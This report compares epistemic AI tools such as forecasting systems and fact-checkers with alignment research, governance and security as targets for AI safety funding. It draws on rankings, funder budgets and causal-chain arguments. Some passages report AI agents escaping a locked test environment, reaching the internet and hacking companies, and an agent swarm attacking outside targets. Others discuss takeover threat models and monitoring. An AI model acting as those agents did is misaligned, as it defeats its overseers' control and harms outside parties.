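# Epistemic AI compared with alignment research and AI governance as a use of safety resources

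## What is epistemic AI, and what does it compete with?

Epistemic AI refers to AI tools and services that help people form accurate beliefs, forecast events and reason well. The field is young and goes by several names. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could handle the arrival of very capable AI, calls it "AI for epistemics" in its essay *AI for AI for Epistemics*. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) prefers "AI for human reasoning", as in *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, its 2025 call for a 12-week programme with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000.

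Much of the interest in epistemic AI comes from people who want to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, including human extinction and the permanent loss of human control over the future. They have limited money, staff, computing power and political attention, which this report calls safety resources. So far these have gone mainly to technical alignment, AI governance and security. The dispute is about how much should go to epistemic AI instead.

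### Three products

A forecasting system takes a question in ordinary language and makes it precise enough to be judged true or false. It then looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for recent evidence, and returns a probability with reasons. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander tried a system from the company FutureSearch. A group of philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, so he asked whether the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, the system returned a probability of 7%, with 212 sources. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human "superforecaster" (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 5 to 10%.

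Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, and nobody can score that forecast before 2040. AI has a good record on questions that resolve within months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to luck. But policy choices usually depend on conditional questions about how likely an outcome is if we take a given action. Experts who spoke to Alexander for a later essay, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions.

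Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a fact-checker that would trace the claims in an article to their sources. The software would split the article into single claims and label each one as fact or opinion, and as new or borrowed. For each borrowed claim, it would follow the citation, and the citations behind that, back towards the original data. It would score the reliability of each link in the chain, adjusting for conflicts of interest and for sources that cite each other in a circle. Readers could tap a sentence to see the whole tree of citations.

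That is a design, but narrower tools are already in use. When a popular two-hour podcast spread vaccine misinformation, software from the fact-checking organisation Full Fact found the passage for its staff. The software also found several members of the British parliament repeating the same misleading claim about migrant numbers, and Full Fact asked them to correct the record.

The research assistant is the most ambitious of these products and the least defined. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, proposes a company or non-profit that would use the best available AI in-house to analyse important questions and publish its reasoning in full, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does. If someone asked such a service what would follow from a proposed rule on AI exports, it could use a method described in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026). The software picks out the main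 actors and simulates their decisions step by step, while a "game-master" program judges the results. It repeats the simulation hundreds of times and reports which choices made the most difference.

A policy analysis is harder to check than a forecast or a citation because it has much less ground truth, meaning an independent way to tell whether an answer is right. People can compare a forecast with what happened, and a citation with the claim it is meant to support. Forethought points out that AI became so good at writing code partly because developers can easily find out whether code works. When that kind of feedback is missing, a tool can get better at satisfying its users without becoming more accurate.

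Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, covers three clusters of tools. The first is epistemic tools, the second helps groups reach and keep agreements (for instance by automating negotiation or treaty verification), and the third targets particular dangers (for instance by automating alignment research). In this report, epistemic AI means only the first cluster. Some of the best-known recommendations cover more than that, so a figure for how many people should work on "AI tools" may not apply to epistemic AI alone.

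### Building the abilities and getting them used

Finnveden divides the work into two kinds in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). One is improving AI's epistemic abilities, in particular faster than its other abilities. For example, AI systems could write many forecasting questions about coming events and check the outcomes themselves, which would provide both a test and training data. The relative speed matters because general progress in AI improves forecasting anyway. Finnveden wants AI to become good at understanding the world before it becomes good at building new technologies, which can cause accidents or be misused. He suspects that this order is safer, but says he is not confident.

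The other kind of work is spreading good AI findings and helping people trust AI appropriately, since they can ignore a reliable system or believe an unreliable one. Projects include an independent organisation that scores popular AI systems on truthfulness, and a law against paying an AI company for favourable treatment in its models' answers.

Finnveden wrote more about building abilities, but he said this was because of how the essay came about, and he did not think the other work was less important. The case for the other work has probably grown stronger since. According to Forethought, the main limit on epistemic tools two years ago was the quality of the underlying models, and now it is more often whether anyone has made the effort to build the tools. As AI does more of the building, Forethought expects the limits to become computing power, trust and ground truth. Timing also matters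 for trust, because a better tool may struggle to displace a mediocre one that won the public's confidence early.

Finnveden warns against two kinds of work on abilities: hand-crafted improvements that the next, larger model will make pointless, and projects that AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to pursue.

### The rivals and the dangers

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A typical project is in interpretability, where researchers study a trained model's internal workings to find out, for example, whether it is deceiving its users.

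AI governance covers laws, standards, agreements and company policies on AI, and the research and advocacy behind them. Alexander's example is a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. He says his own movement has poured its money and energy into it. When he asked the forecasting systems about the treaty's chances, FutureSearch estimated 1% and Preseen estimated 2.2%.

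Security means protecting AI models, the computers they run on and other critical systems from theft, sabotage and attack. A typical project would secure an AI company's network so that a foreign intelligence service could not copy its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also think that if powerful models spread less easily, rival developers may find it easier to agree not to race, and it would be harder for a rogue model to copy itself to outside computers.

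These fields overlap. Scalable oversight, for example, is the study of how people can judge AI work that they could not judge alone. Finnveden counts it as epistemic work, and alignment researchers count it as part of their own field.

People in all these fields are trying to prevent a catastrophe, but not all the same one. A threat model is a specific account of how AI could lead to catastrophe, and four recur in this debate. Misalignment is the threat that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, in the worst case taking power from humans. Misuse is the threat that people use AI to do great harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Power concentration is the threat that a small group uses AI to seize or entrench control over everyone else. Gradual disempowerment is the threat that humans lose influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces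 them in the economy, culture and government.

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has all four on its list of pressing problems. It also lists "AI-enhanced decision making", which is a possible remedy rather than a danger like the other four. That makes it awkward to compare them directly by asking how big each problem is.

### Why the next dollar matters

A donor choosing between these fields needs to know the marginal value of each, which is the good done by the next dollar or person added to it. The donor does not need to know which field matters most in total, because alignment could be far more important than epistemic AI and still be the worse place for the next million dollars if it already has most of the money it can use well.

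For example, a 1% forecast for the treaty is little help in deciding whether to fund the campaign for it. Given the stakes, the campaign might be an excellent buy if more money could raise the chance to 2%, but the money would be wasted if the chance would stay at 1% whatever anyone spent.

A common way to estimate marginal value is to split it into scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase a field's resources, which is higher when the field is small. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar.

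Suppose there are two fields. Solving the first field's problem would be worth 100 units of good, doubling its resources would solve 10% of the problem, and it has $200 million a year. Another $1 million is a 0.5% increase, which solves about 0.05% of the problem and yields 0.05 units. Solving the second field's problem would be worth only 20 units, and doubling its resources would solve only 5% of the problem, but it has just $5 million a year. Another $1 million is a 20% increase, which solves about 1% of the problem and yields 0.2 units. The extra money therefore does four times as much good in the second field, even though that field is worse on both scale and tractability. If tractability stayed the same, this advantage would disappear once the second field's budget reached $20 million.

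Epistemic AI looks neglected, but how neglected depends on what it is compared with. Qureshi (2025), in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for 80,000 Hours, contrasts a handful of projects on epistemic and coordination tools with the billions going into general AI agents. But a donor to AI safety is choosing between epistemic AI and alignment, governance or security, which are also tiny beside commercial AI. Qureshi also concedes that companies will build some of the tools anyway. Financial traders will pay for forecasts, for example, but hardly anyone will pay for help with ethical reasoning. A philanthropist therefore gets credit only for the counterfactual share, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the work. That may be only a few months' head start, although Qureshi thinks a few months could matter a great deal when AI is moving fast.

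80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*, an older profile of a neighbouring field, rated that field "moderately tractable". It raised two concerns: some of the known techniques might soon stop yielding gains, and institutions might not adopt them. AI has eased the first concern, at least for forecasting, but has done less to ease the second.

### Two intuitions

Each of these fields depends on a theory of change, the chain of causes by which its supporters expect the work to reach its goal. In security the chain can be short, as when engineers fix a vulnerability that thieves would have used to steal a model. The chain is longer for a forecasting tool, because someone has to build it and an official has to consult it, believe the answer, and then make a different decision that lowers the risk. People who disagree about epistemic AI tend to disagree about how much the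 length of this chain matters.

Supporters of epistemic AI argue that better judgement helps against nearly any danger, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Alignment research, by contrast, does little about a dictator with an obedient AI. Finnveden argues that better judgement would help people avoid "unforced errors". Hardly any powerful people want AI to take over, so if it does, the most likely reason is that they underestimated the risk. He writes that his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk.

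That is a large claim about scale. It describes a world in which the problem of bad judgement about AI takeover has been solved, which no single project will bring about. A supporter still has to show how far the next dollar moves people towards that world. The argument also assumes that catastrophe would come from error, so it is weaker where someone intends harm. Forethought acknowledges that forecasting and planning tools could help such people too.

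Skeptics argue that the further a piece of work is from a harm, the less likely it is to prevent it, because each extra step is another chance for the effect to disappear. Finnveden shares some of this doubt. One strategy is to build impressive forecasting demonstrations so that governments and AI companies will invest in AI forecasting, but he is unsure it would work because people may go by their gut sense of how smart the models are. Human forecasting never became widely used either, though he expects AI forecasting to do better. Qureshi also finds the paths to impact in epistemic AI less tested than those in more mature fields.

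Alexander complains that clever people keep repeating claims that a minute with an AI would correct, but he admits that he too dismissed the forecasting systems' answer when they gave the treaty almost no chance. His excuse was that the question was too unlike the ones on which they had proved themselves. He may have been right. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI solved one.

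## How do advocates and skeptics rank it?

Most published rankings of epistemic AI come from Forethought and 80,000 Hours. Besides the recommendations by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt and by Qureshi, there are two by William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought who helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One covers how the whole movement should divide its people. The other, written with his colleague Fin Moorhouse, lists projects for someone to start. The four rankings are hard to compare because they use different units, draw on different groups of people and include different kinds of work.

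| Who | Recommendation | Out of what | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, Forethought, March 2025 | About 30% now, perhaps more than half later | People working on existential risk | Epistemic tools, coordination tools and tools against particular dangers, including automated safety research |
| Qureshi, 80,000 Hours, September 2025 | A few hundred more people | No fixed group | Epistemic and coordination tools |
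| MacAskill, October 2025 | 15% now, 30% or more later | People in effective altruism | Eleven neglected areas, one of which is AI for better reasoning, decision-making and coordination |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2026 | Fifth of eight, in rough order of excitement | Projects that readers may have overlooked | AI for collective epistemics |

### What the numbers measure

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's 30% includes people who don't work on epistemic tools, such as an alignment researcher who spends a year collecting worked examples so that AI can later do the same research, or an engineer who builds AI screening for dangerous viruses. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not say how many of the 30% should work on epistemic tools, so someone who thinks the right share for those is 5% does not necessarily disagree with them.

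Advocates prefer this work to direct technical research because they expect AI to do most of the important work eventually. Someone who prepares the data and tests for automated alignment research could then direct far more thinking than one person could do by hand. Forethought also considers the area under-explored relative to its importance. The first argument applies better to automated research than to epistemic tools, because an AI system can run alignment experiments without waiting for anyone, while an official still has to act on a forecast.

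Advocates who prefer epistemic AI to political work argue that many people can build tools at the same time without getting in each other's way, while people in politics compete for influence over a few important decisions. A team can also build a tool without anyone's permission, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology usually requires others to agree.

80,000 Hours is more cautious. In a summary posted to introduce the article, Zershaaneh Qureshi rates the area "sometimes recommended" and tells readers that they might do even more good in one of the organisation's top priority areas. Part of the reason is that there are few jobs to apply for and many people would have to start their own project. Qureshi also expects some of the work to achieve very little and some of it to do harm, for example because AI that forecasts well may also plan well, which is one of the things people fear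 about AI. But Qureshi notes that Forethought's researchers are more optimistic and says that 80,000 Hours may be underrating the area.

Forethought and 80,000 Hours are closer in headcount than they sound. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025. Forethought's 30% of that would be 330 people, which is also "a few hundred". Qureshi's few hundred would all work on epistemic and coordination tools, so 80,000 Hours may even want more people on those than Forethought does. The comparison is rough, because Forethought's percentage applies to everyone working on existential risk, including those in biosecurity, and Qureshi is asking for people on top of those already there. They differ more clearly on what comes next, since Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt already expect that the share could pass half,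 while Qureshi wants the first few hundred to find out whether the field is promising.

MacAskill's percentages cover a group of eleven areas, including AI for reasoning and coordination, the welfare of AI systems, AI-assisted coups and the governance of outer space. An equal split would give AI for reasoning and coordination about 1.4% of the movement's people now and 2.7% later. MacAskill does not want an equal split, but he does not say what the shares should be.

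MacAskill's claim about marginal value is stronger than his percentages. He thinks that someone who joins one of these areas will generally do more good than one more person in technical safety or safety-related governance. He argues that technical safety has training programmes that supply it with people, and some employers that pay around $1 million a year including shares, while many of the other areas have almost no supply of new people. This argument is based on neglect, so it applies to space governance as much as to forecasting tools. He concedes that these areas cannot yet take in many people, so he expects most people who are interested to work elsewhere for now and switch later.

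The list of eight projects ranks epistemic AI higher than the fifth place of "collective epistemics" suggests. The second project, "automated macrostrategy", would build tests, training data and software to make AI better at big strategic and philosophical questions, which is also epistemic AI in the sense used here. The top project is an independent organisation to test the character of AI models, including their intellectual honesty, which is close to the truthfulness scoring that Finnveden proposed in 2024. The other two projects above "collective epistemics" are an organisation that checks models for sabotage and hidden backdoors, and one that would broker deals with AI systems that might be misaligned. The list does not include ordinary alignment research or a campaign for a treaty, so we cannot tell from it whether MacAskill and Moorhouse would rank epistemic AI above those.

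These four rankings are also not fully independent. Forethought employs MacAskill and Moorhouse and published the essay by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt. Qureshi drew extensively on that essay and thanks Vaintrob for input. The most enthusiastic statement is FLF's description of its own programme's subject, which its announcement, *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, says "could be decisive in averting existential risk". I would give the four together about the weight of one and a half independent opinions in favour.

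### The case for political will

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, makes the fullest case for putting something else first, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Segerie argues that people already know many ways to reduce the risk from AI, but companies and governments are not using them. The argument is about research in general, not epistemic AI in particular.

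One piece of evidence is a set of ratings by SaferAI, which grades AI companies on how they manage risk. The best company, Anthropic, scored 35%. A company could score 59% without inventing anything, by copying every good practice already found in the industry. Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to think solving misalignment would take a brilliant insight. Shlegeris now thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would deal with much of the problem, but has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will carry out.

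Segerie uses estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, to show how much political will could reduce risk. Greenblatt's "Plan D" is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. "Plan A" is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt first put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, and later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%. The revision lowers the relative reduction in risk from 84% to 58%, which is still very large.

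These are one forecaster's judgements about two very different worlds. Like Finnveden's claim about well-calibrated beliefs, they don't show what one more person could change. Segerie has only scattered evidence on that question. The best example is from Canada, where a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded a cross-party group of members of parliament to sign a public statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, 40 members of Congress have now publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. That number has doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023. But AI also became far more capable and more famous over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the rise advocates caused.

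Segerie also cites some evidence that persuasion is slow. In one study, ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Segerie concludes that a single meeting with a minister's adviser will achieve almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message many times from independent sources. That seems right to me, but it means advocacy takes more resources than the Canadian story suggests.

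*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* calls for a ratio of researchers to advocates closer to one to one, or even three advocates for every researcher. A 2025 estimate counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US work on AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. If the total stayed the same, about 73 people would have to switch from research to advocacy to make the numbers equal, and about 138 to reach three advocates per researcher. Segerie declares an interest, since CeSIA does this kind of advocacy.

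Some advocates want to prevent anyone from building the most powerful AI. Gabriel Alfour started ControlAI's "Direct Institutional Plan", a campaign aimed at the risk of extinction from superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of this risk, so many think tanks are wrong to worry about respectability and persuasion before people have been told about the problem. A fact-checker or a forecasting system is a slow way to inform people if its users never think to ask about extinction. Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk and philosophy, also worries that a movement devoted to problems like those on MacAskill's list could make a pause harder to agree on.

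### Where the money goes

Funders rarely publish rankings, but their budgets give some idea of their priorities. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders that together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because some of the funders give to each other. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

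| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250 million | An estimate for "AI resilience", which includes defence against biological and cyber threats |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | About $200 million | Money for AI safety that it directs, largely on behalf of other donors |
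| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Grants that it organises, mostly but not only on AI |

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the same three kinds of work received $168 million in 2024 and $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years.

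None of these budgets separates alignment from security, and Coefficient Giving does not mention policy grants in its total. There is also no clear total for AI governance. The post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86% of about $34 million under AI and 7% under biological risks, but its AI category covers everything from interpretability to campaigning.

Staff numbers give a better breakdown. McAleese counted 620 people at 68 technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations doing governance, policy and advocacy. Only five of the technical groups, with a total of 21 people, come under "AI security". That count excludes the people who guard the models inside AI companies, so it is weak evidence of how neglected security is. The estimates for government bodies were 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the EU's AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

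These figures are rough. McAleese searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, estimated their staff from their websites, and guessed what fraction of people at the broader institutes worked on safety. A commenter from one such institute thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there belonged in the count. Another thought the total was too low because it missed academics who work on safety but don't call it that. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one place and 40 in the other. The figures also predate the 2026 surge in funding.

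Public money and company support add to the total. The UK institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from foundations, AI companies and others. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised UK researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

Neither Manifund's table nor McAleese's categories list epistemic AI separately. The closest figure is for FLF's fellowship. According to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-written site and so a weak source, the 2025 programme had 30 fellows and produced more than 25 projects. Their stipends would have come to between $750,000 and $1.5 million, less than half a percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to its three areas that year. This certainly underestimates the whole field, because it omits FLF's other costs, the researchers at Forethought, and companies such as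 FutureSearch that sell forecasts. But the omitted spending would have to be very large to close the gap.

Epistemic AI's small budget could mean that there are few teams to fund, as MacAskill and Qureshi both suggest, rather than that funders have considered the field and rejected it. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reports that both Coefficient Giving and Longview have evaluated Forethought and recommend it to other donors. Funders also pay for people to improve beliefs about AI. Coefficient Giving is giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress and describes where it is heading. Epoch has much the same purpose as many epistemic tools, but it produces research on AI rather than AI tools for reasoning.

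The budgets also don't show how close the field is to the 30% that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend. Any grant money that Redwood or Resolution spends on automating safety research counts toward that 30%, but no funder reports it separately. The field could also reach 30% by their definition while spending almost nothing on forecasting or fact-checking.

### Disagreements about facts and about threats

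Some of these disputes are about checkable facts. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think political work is crowded around a few levers, but Segerie's experience is the opposite. People often tell Segerie that an institution is "already covered" when one person gave one talk there in 2023. Segerie guesses that perhaps five people in all of France meet politicians and journalists about these risks, and that fewer than five core AI safety organisations spend any time on the UN. Both views could be right, since many more people may do this work in Washington than in Paris. A survey of who meets which officials would settle much of the dispute and cost very little compared with the grants at stake.

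Whether forecasts change minds is also a factual question, and a more important one for epistemic AI. Segerie expects AI to become excellent at forecasting but thinks that "people don’t care about forecasts". As evidence, Segerie says that forecasters with good records have raised the alarm and most people have ignored them. These forecasters include the team behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might run out of control. Yet *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also credits *AI 2027* with reaching some of the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs matter most, and calls for more scenarios like it. Segerie also wants safety advocates to publish predictions in advance so that they get credit when they are right, and praises a viral video that showed several claims by a prominent French skeptic to be false. Forecasting, keeping track records and fact-checking are all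 epistemic work, so Segerie's evidence seems to me to count more against presenting a bare probability than against epistemic work in general.

Other disagreements come from which threat a person fears most. MacAskill admits that his case for the neglected areas will look very weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, because then almost nothing matters except preventing it. Someone more worried about power concentration has less reason to put the next million dollars into alignment. The chance of takeover is also a factual question, but evidence is unlikely to settle it before the money has to be spent.

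Different estimates of the chance of catastrophe also drive a dispute within AI governance. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, fears that governments will act too early and lock in bad rules. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* attributes the disagreement to Ball's low estimate. Segerie argues that if the chance of takeover is about one in two, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a bad law.

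Fear of takeover alone does not determine how people rank epistemic AI, though. MacAskill says that several people with much higher estimates of takeover risk than his agree, to varying degrees, that the neglected areas are important. Finnveden and Segerie both worry about takeover, and both think the main problem is that powerful people underestimate it. Segerie would keep sending people to talk to them. Segerie also thinks it would be enormously valuable for politicians to reason better in general, but only as a project for after the world has dealt with AGI. That would be too late if Finnveden is right about what would cause a takeover.

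## What has to go right for a reasoning tool to lower the risk?

Suppose an AI company plans to start training its next model in January. A forecasting tool estimates a 15% chance that the company will lose control of that model within a year if training starts on time, and a 9% chance if the company first spends three months improving its monitoring. The company's leaders read the forecast.

A reasoning tool lowers the risk only if seven things go right. Its estimates have to be accurate, and someone has to turn it into a usable product. Leaders have to adopt it and trust it to the right degree. It then has to change their beliefs and their decision, and the new decision has to make a catastrophe less likely.

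### One forecast, link by link

The estimates are hard to check even afterwards. If the company waits, nobody learns what would have happened in January. If it goes ahead and nothing goes wrong, a 15% forecast could still have been right. Forecasters usually get around this by scoring many similar questions, but there are few dangerous training runs to score. Finnveden suggests finding out which kinds of reasoning do well on questions that resolve within a year, then having AI systems reason the same way about the more distant future. Researchers could also train a model only on old data and test it on what happened next. Finnveden says this is surprisingly awkward in practice, because articles that look old sometimes contain later edits that give the answer away.

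The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects more broadly to using such numbers in public policy, where a government has to justify the burdens it places on other people. It accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A company that delays its own training run does bear most of the burden itself, but that doesn't make the estimate any more reliable.

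Whoever builds the product needs information that outsiders usually lack, such as the results of an AI company's internal safety tests. Finnveden wants AI companies to start their own teams for this kind of work, partly so builders stay close to users. Outside groups may also be getting better access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, has begun working with "embedded evaluators", independent inspectors with roughly the access of an employee.

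There are some signs of adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, that it has informed leading AI companies' policies on scaling up their models. It also says it can't share many of the details, so outsiders can't tell whether its work changed what any company did. Finnveden guesses that human forecasting never caught on because, although it is useful, it doesn't let a good forecaster beat experienced professionals at their own jobs. He expects AI to do better because people already measure AI systems with numbers, and because people who ignore these systems will eventually be at a serious disadvantage.

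Trust in the tool may be easier to win before it gives an answer. Finnveden notes that people who think they are right expect a good method to confirm their view, so they may support it until it gives a different answer. The company in the example could agree in advance what probability would lead it to postpone a run. Leaders who first hear of the tool when its answer puts their January start date in doubt will be much more inclined to find fault with it.

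The forecast also has to contain something new. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Those estimates are for AI as a whole, but a leader with that outlook might not be surprised by 15% for a single model. The useful new information is that waiting would lower the risk by six percentage points, because that bears directly on the decision.

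Leaders do sometimes change their minds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names two things that convinced him AI development had to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. An incident at a rival company, rather than a forecasting tool, therefore did much to persuade him, though he then based a forecast on it.

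Anthropic has since made almost exactly the decision in the example. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted this. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

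It is less clear whether the delay lowered the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since the company's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. But his estimate leaves out what Anthropic did with the six weeks. If its engineers prevented a theft of the weights, the risk fell even though dangerous capabilities will arrive on nearly the same date. In the January example, too, most of the benefit would have to come from the better monitoring.

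With this many steps, at least one will often fail. But a forecasting tool can be used many times. Once a company has an accurate product that its leaders trust, it can use that product to inform every later training run, and only the last few steps have to go right again each time.

### Alignment, law and security

For an alignment technique to lower the risk, researchers have to find it, developers have to adopt it, and it has to keep working on stronger models. Amodei describes one way a technique, such as using interpretability to detect deception, could spread. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes this mechanism but notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates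 may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff.

The condition most likely to fail is probably that the work carries over to stronger models. Amodei thinks that studying the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and that today's models are far more informative. The same problem could return if future models differ as much from today's as today's do from those of 2023. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly in September that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

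A government has to draft, pass and enforce a law, and if the danger crosses borders, other countries have to copy it. Drafting is the easiest step. Amodei has outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes political institutions as very slow. Companies can also resist. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

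Enforcement would be difficult as well. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary judgement calls. Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. As for other countries adopting the law, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States can't pause because China won't.

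A security measure has to be designed, installed and strong enough to stop real attackers. Companies can test all three fairly cheaply by hiring people to attack it. The main weakness is unexpected attackers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even perfect security for the weights doesn't protect against a dangerous model that the company releases itself.

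| Option | Links | Probably the weakest | What people can check early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tool | Accurate, built, adopted, trusted, beliefs change, decisions change, risk falls | A change of decision while rivals keep racing | Accuracy on short-term questions, and who uses the tool |
| Alignment technique | Found, adopted, works on stronger models | Stronger models | Results on today's models, and which companies use it |
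| Law | Drafted, passed, enforced, copied abroad | Passage and copying abroad | The text and the votes |
| Security measure | Designed, installed, stops real attackers | Attackers nobody expected | Results of staged attacks |

The reasoning tool has the most links, but the count depends partly on how finely we divide each chain. "Passed" is one link for a law, yet it requires a majority of legislators to hear about the danger, believe it is real and vote for the law. Similarly, "adopted" is one link for an alignment technique, though a manager must first accept the technique's drawbacks. Security does have a shorter chain for a narrow goal such as preventing theft, because it requires little persuasion.

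Early checks matter more than the number of links in the chain. A team building a reasoning tool can find out within a year whether its forecasts are accurate and whether anyone at an AI company reads them, and a funder can stop paying if not. An alignment researcher can get good results for years without learning whether the technique will work on the model that matters. But the easiest checks on epistemic AI come at the start of the chain, and the strongest objection to it is about a later link, what leaders do once they know the truth.

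### Error or incentives?

Finnveden argues for better judgement because he thinks an AI takeover would mostly be an "unforced error". He thinks the same of human extinction, because few people want it and he strongly suspects that those who do could be stopped.

He made that argument in 2024. The events of 2026 weaken the simple version of it, because they show that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic don't need a forecasting tool to learn that AI is dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That same week, Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that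 he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust.

Some people use incentives to explain why developers keep building AI they consider dangerous. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes an engineer who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone but that quitting would barely change the odds, while staying brings excellent pay and status. A company can reason the same way about its rivals. For both, the size of the danger matters less than how much they could reduce it by stopping. A forecast that raises the overall danger from 10% to 30% therefore wouldn't change the decision of someone who expects the others to carry on regardless.

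Another, more public-spirited reason to continue comes from Pachocki, who says in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

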